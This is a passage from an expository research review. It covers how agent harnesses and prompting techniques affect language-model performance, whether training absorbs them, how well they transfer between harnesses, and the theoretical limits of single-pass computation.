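*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines a similar question about cheaper training. It adapts two concepts from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For instance, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders too. Capabilities therefore spread to more developers, but the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first.

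The same reasoning applies to an enhancement that everyone can use. The access effect lets an enhanced weak model outperform an unenhanced strong one, but the performance effect improves the strong model too. Pilz and colleagues identify an exception when performance nears a ceiling, because the leader has little left to gain and others can catch up. Something close to this happened on the theory-of-mind tests. Even a tiny lead can still be worth a lot in fields such as trading or litigation, where the reward goes to whoever outperforms an opponent.

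Gundlach and colleagues apply the argument to harnesses. They accept that good harnesses could erode the advantage of expensive models by improving cheap ones, but consider greater concentration more likely, for three reasons:

- Harnesses may help expensive models more than cheap ones. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish this.
- Harnesses may become expensive to develop and run, as companies spend more compute on optimising them and use many models together.
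- A company that owns both a model and a harness can adapt each to the other. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code, which outsiders cannot easily copy.

The evidence on the resources needed to build a good harness is mixed. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the models that built harnesses typically needed only about five trial runs on the sample questions. But the best harnesses came from strong models that reasoned at length. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 71.1 percent with harnesses that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at low reasoning effort and 85.6 percent with those it wrote at the highest effort. On the joint development of models and harnesses, tests by METR and by Liu and Han found that Claude models did not clearly perform better in Claude Code than in simpler harnesses.

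A developer can also slow imitators by restricting access to its model's outputs, which distillation requires. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a company whose lead comes from a better base model is harder to imitate than one that fine-tunes a publicly available model on private data. Harnesses can leak too, as Claude Code's did in March 2026. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a leak helps rivals much more if the harness works well with any model than if it suits only one.

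The case for diffusion would be stronger if weak models gained more than strong ones on difficult, open-ended tasks, if harnesses remained as useful when moved between developers' models, and if distilled models matched their teachers outside the subjects they trained on. Concentration would be better supported if stronger models gained more on tasks where no model scores near the minimum or maximum, or if companies' own pairings of model and harness consistently beat outside ones. So far, weak models have come closest to strong ones on tests that code can largely solve, while on Hu and colleagues' program-building tasks only the newest models consistently benefited from the richer harness.

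## Techniques that newer models perform unprompted

A prompt or harness that helps one generation of models often does little for the next, because developers have trained the newer models to do the same thing without it. This is called absorption. Chain of thought is the best-known example.

Developers can train a model to use a technique unprompted by running it with the prompt or harness, keeping the successful outputs, and training it to produce similar ones without either. They can also use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which makes the model plan or check its work more often if doing so produces more correct answers.

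When a newer model does unprompted what an older model needed a prompt to do, it is easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose a planning prompt raises an old model's score from 40 to 55 percent. Its successor, trained to plan, scores 60 percent without the prompt and 61 percent with it. A forecaster who adds the prompt's 15-point gain to the new model's 20-point gain expects 75 percent, but those 20 points already include most of the prompt's gain.

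If a technique improves a newer model's score only slightly, that does not prove the model already performs the technique unprompted, since the score could also be near the test's maximum. For a technique such as planning, the evidence is stronger if the model visibly plans without being told to and the test still leaves room for improvement.

### OpenAI's post-training and METR's additions

In 2024, METR compared what OpenAI's post-training had added to GPT-4 with what outsiders could add afterwards. It ran three versions of GPT-4 (the pretrained model, the first public release and the June 2023 update) in the same basic harness, which offered little more than a command line and Python. The 195 tasks included repairing servers, copying a simple game and answering questions with web research. The success rate rose from 5 percent for the pretrained model to 30 percent for the June update,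 a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding.

METR then kept the June model and improved the harness. It switched to OpenAI's format for tool calls and added tools for browsing and editing files. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. Together, these changes raised the success rate to 38 percent, an 8-point gain that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training removed about 26 percent of the pretrained model's errors, and METR's changes removed about 11 percent of those that remained.

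This result is consistent with absorption, but other explanations are possible. METR never tested its better tools on the pretrained model, where they might have helped just as little. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for that model, which probably exaggerates OpenAI's contribution. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and full access to the weights might have produced larger gains. METR's 2026 comparison of simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which used much stronger models, also found no significant difference.

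### Medprompt and o1-preview

Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers developed in 2023, is a better test because it has separate parts. For each medical exam question, a program finds similar solved questions and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. The model then answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most common answer becomes the final one. Each part improved GPT-4's results.

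*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these techniques still helped o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its tests included MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and the Japanese medical licensing exam, which the model could not have memorized because the exam took place after its training data ended.

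| Model and prompt | MedQA | Japanese exam, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, five solved examples | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| o1-preview, question only | 96.0% | 98.2% |

Medprompt removed 47 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's errors on MedQA. With a simple prompt, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt and cost less to run.

The parts of Medprompt had different effects on o1-preview. Adding five solved examples clearly lowered its MedQA score and slightly lowered its average across all the tests. A prompt tailored to medical questions helped slightly, and voting across runs with shuffled answer options improved the results on every test. A ceiling effect can't explain why the solved examples lowered the MedQA score, though it could explain a small gain at 96 percent, especially as MedQA contains some faulty questions.

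Training had therefore built in step-by-step reasoning but not voting. This is consistent with the finding that voting still removes a substantial share of reasoning models' errors. Prompts could also still affect how much o1-preview reasoned. The model tended to score higher when Nori and colleagues told it to take its time than when they told it that an emergency required a quick answer.

### Parts of a harness that Anthropic dropped

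Most evidence about the absorption of agent harnesses comes from developers' accounts of their own products. These are case reports, not controlled experiments. In one of them, an Anthropic engineer describes a harness that builds a complete application from a request of one to four sentences. It divides the work among three Claude agents:

- The planner expands the request into a detailed specification.
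- The generator writes the code. At first it worked in "sprints", each covering one feature.
- The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and reports faults for the generator to fix.

An earlier harness had also used context resets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as its input filled up, so the harness periodically cleared the conversation and started a new agent with a handover note. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, and the engineer removed the resets. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints too, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

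The planner remained because without it, the generator worked directly from the short request and built applications with fewer features. The evaluator also remained, but it now checked the application at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. For easier applications, it had become an unnecessary expense. In a music production program that took about four hours and cost $124 to build, it still found serious gaps: users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button did not record.

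The account gives no scores, and its conclusions rest on one engineer's judgement of a few applications. The main run with sprints used Opus 4.5 to build a video game maker, while the run without them used Opus 4.6 to build the music program, so the two runs don't show how much sprints would have added to the newer model. After a more drastic cut made the results worse, the engineer removed parts one at a time, which can undervalue parts that overlap.

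### New kinds of help for newer models

Stronger models can also use help that earlier ones could not. In many harnesses, every tool result goes into the model's input, so a model that needs one column of a large table has to read the whole table. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes letting the model write code that calls the tools and filters the results, so that only the code's output enters its input. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, this raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3 to 61.6 percent, removing 30 percent of its errors. The model, rather than the harness, decided which results entered its input, but it still needed the harness to provide somewhere to run the code.

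Another example is compaction, in which a model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent on BrowseComp regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent. Part of this rise must come from better general research skills, and Anthropic does not report scores without compaction for the two Opus models. But Sonnet's flat score suggests that the value of a summary depends on how well the model chooses what to keep.

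Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company's agents originally worked in one computing environment because earlier models could not manage several. Newer models could, and the single environment then limited them, so Anthropic rebuilt the software to let one agent use many environments.

Training can teach a model when to run code or what to write in its notes, but it can't provide a computer to run the code or a disk to store the notes. Techniques that only tell a model how to proceed should therefore be absorbed into training more fully than those that give it tools or storage.

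### Training a model inside a harness

Developers have to run an agent in some harness to train it with reinforcement learning, because a model alone cannot open a file or run a test. Training then reinforces whatever led to success in that harness, including general skills, such as finding the faulty function in a program, and habits specific to the harness, such as the exact form of a command. A model can therefore learn to do what one part of a harness did for it while becoming more dependent on another part.

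*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) separates these two effects. While a 9-billion-parameter model learned to repair software, a second model wrote advice on better repair strategies, and a third revised the agent's tools and "hooks" (code that runs automatically at set points in the agent's work). On three sets of repair tasks, this co-training beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 6.4 to 12.6 points. The gains from the advice persisted after the researchers removed it, but removing the tools and hooks lowered scores by up to 7.7 points.

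A harness can also help less if a model receives it only after training. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on simulated household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The sparsest harness described each tool in one line. A second also listed the valid tools at every step, and the fullest added detailed instructions and a note of what the agent was carrying. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.5 points lower when it trained with the sparsest harness and received the fullest only at test time than when it trained with the fullest from the start.

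Further training partly closed this gap. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained with a different algorithm, scored 67.6 percent when it received the fullest harness only at test time. Training it in that harness for a fifth as long as its original training raised the score to 75.9 percent, still 6.2 points below a model trained in the harness from the start.

Kim and colleagues also renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into 5 without changing what they did. An agent that had learned to write a "Go" command now had to use "ReceptacleControl" with "navigate_to" as an argument. After training with the sparsest harness, one 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 2.7 percent of tasks with the new tools, compared with 13.5 percent before training. Some trained agents invented plausible commands, such as "GoTo", that did not exist. Models trained with the fullest harness handled the change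 much better, probably because they had learned to read the tool descriptions. These were small models in a narrow environment, and the simulator itself supplied the list of valid tools, which real harnesses can rarely match.

### What carries over to another harness

A trained model usually keeps some of its gain when it is moved to another harness. In *SKT* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B improved by 4.35 to 9.86 points in one harness after learning from recorded runs in another, but in every comparison it improved more when the runs came from the test harness itself. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that a trained 4-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of models trained with rival methods when moved to Claude Code and OpenClaw, although it scored lower there than in its original harness.

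In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only in the ZeroClaw harness raised its score by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 points in Codex, two harnesses it had not practiced in. Training in all three harnesses raised those scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points. Training in ZeroClaw alone therefore produced about a third of the OpenClaw gain and about a quarter of the Codex gain. Training in all three also produced a higher score in ZeroClaw than training in ZeroClaw alone.

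Training sometimes makes a model worse in an unfamiliar harness. *CoTrace* (2026) trained a model on command-line tasks while its harness also changed. The table shows how many SWE-bench Lite bugs each version of the model fixed in its own harness and in mini-SWE-agent, which it had not trained in.

| Version of the model | mini-SWE-agent | Own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 37.3% |
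| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

In mini-SWE-agent, the fine-tuned model scored 10 points below the original, mostly because it often stopped without submitting any change to the code. This happened in 155 runs, compared with 64 in the model's own harness. Reinforcement learning improved the score by 2.0 points in mini-SWE-agent and 3.7 points in the model's own harness. The gains were small partly because of the change of harness and partly because software repair was a new kind of task for these models.

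Developers try to avoid this dependence by training in many harnesses. The report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) says that commercial harnesses are a poor source of variety because their parts are hard to separate, so its developers combined small, interchangeable parts into many "mini-harnesses". *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared this kind of training with training in one harness. The largest improvements were in tracking progress, following procedures and recovering from errors, which should be useful in any harness.

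The benefit is not guaranteed. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an already fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,543 recorded attempts from four harnesses. They tested two methods of choosing which attempts to reinforce. The first compared each attempt with others at the same task in the same harness, and the second compared it with attempts in all four. The first method raised the average score in the training harnesses by 0.48 points and the second by 0.77. In a fifth harness not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points respectively, neither distinguishable from zero.

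The choice of harness affected success rates much more than the training did. Averaged over all versions of the model, they ranged from 2.1 percent in Aider to 9.3 percent in OpenHands. Scores this low make a floor effect possible, and a stronger model might have learned more from the same variety of harnesses. Le and colleagues also had no version trained in only one harness, so their experiment cannot show how much performance a model loses when it moves to another harness or whether the variety helped.

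### What a single pass cannot compute

Some of what a harness does may be impossible to train into a model of the same size. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove a version of this claim using a route-finding problem in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*.

A model that can answer only whether a one-way street leads directly from junction A to junction B can still be used to work out whether a driver can get from any junction on a map to any other. A simple harness uses the model to list the junctions the driver can reach directly from the start, then repeats the process for each junction on the list, adding any new ones, until it finds the destination or runs out of junctions. A map with 100 junctions takes at most 10,000 questions (100 × 100).

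By contrast, a model that has to answer in one pass takes the same number of consecutive steps however large the map is, because it runs a fixed number of layers in sequence and each layer does its calculations in parallel. Complexity theorists widely believe that a fixed number of such steps is not enough to solve the route problem on every map, although nobody has proved it. (Formally, they assume that NL, a class that includes the route problem, is not contained in TC⁰, the class of problems that shallow parallel circuits can solve.) If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can match the harness on all maps.

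A short chain of thought does not remove the limit. If its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, there are so few possible chains that a shallow circuit could check all of them at once. For example, there are only 1,024 chains of ten symbols if each symbol can take two values. But with a much longer chain, the model can write down the list of junctions, reread it and continue, as the harness did. Adding layers as the maps get larger also helps because it allows more consecutive steps.

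The theorem concerns answering correctly on every map, with no limit on map size. It does not show that a particular model will fail on the maps it is given in practice, or rule out absorption by models that reason at length.

### Attempts to train a harness into a model

Gai and colleagues also tested the limit in practice. They combined very small models, with about 680,000 parameters, with harnesses that search and backtrack to complete sequences of nested brackets and solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box to a target. They then trained "student" models of the same size on written records of the searches. Students that started from the original model performed about as well as that model did alone, and much worse than it did with its harness. Training on twenty times as many records made little difference.

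Three changes narrowed the gap:

- **A larger student.** With one search method, the largest students overtook the harness on Sokoban. With another, the gap in accuracy shrank from 65 points to 13 but never closed.
- **A simpler harness.** One harness only deleted the last four symbols after a mistake and let the model try again. On familiar kinds of bracket sequence, a student of the same size came within about 3 points of this harness. On unfamiliar ones, it scored at most 68 percent, against 87 percent for the harness with a perfect error checker.
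- **Longer reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model trained to write out only the first few steps did far worse than the same model with a harness. It caught up once it had learned to write at least 19 of the 20 steps.

The same pattern appeared with a practical language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which solved about 31 percent of a set of competition maths problems with its reasoning mode off. A harness that called the model 85 times to write and merge solutions reached 43.6 percent. A student model of the same size, trained on records of this process, levelled off near 36 percent, less than half of the gain. When the harness made only a few calls, the student recovered most of the gain.

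A 4-billion-parameter student scored higher than the smaller model with its harness. But this does not show that the student learned to do what the harness does, because a larger model would probably have scored higher even without that training.

In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), models learned from the outputs of a harness and then did as well or better without it, which seems to contradict these results. On a legal test, reconnecting the harness could hurt performance, because it retrieved similar cases that pointed to obvious but wrong charges, and the model relied on them instead of comparing the options itself. These harnesses followed short routines, such as drafting an answer and verifying it, or planning a solution and carrying it out. Gai and colleagues' student models also did best with simple harnesses, so the two papers are compatible if short routines are easy to absorb and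 long searches are not.

Gai and colleagues found a similar divide with QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in mathematical proof. Merging solutions from up to seven calls gave no clear gain. A harness with three levels of merging improved its results, but a written record of the harness's work would have been more than five times the input length they considered for training a student model.
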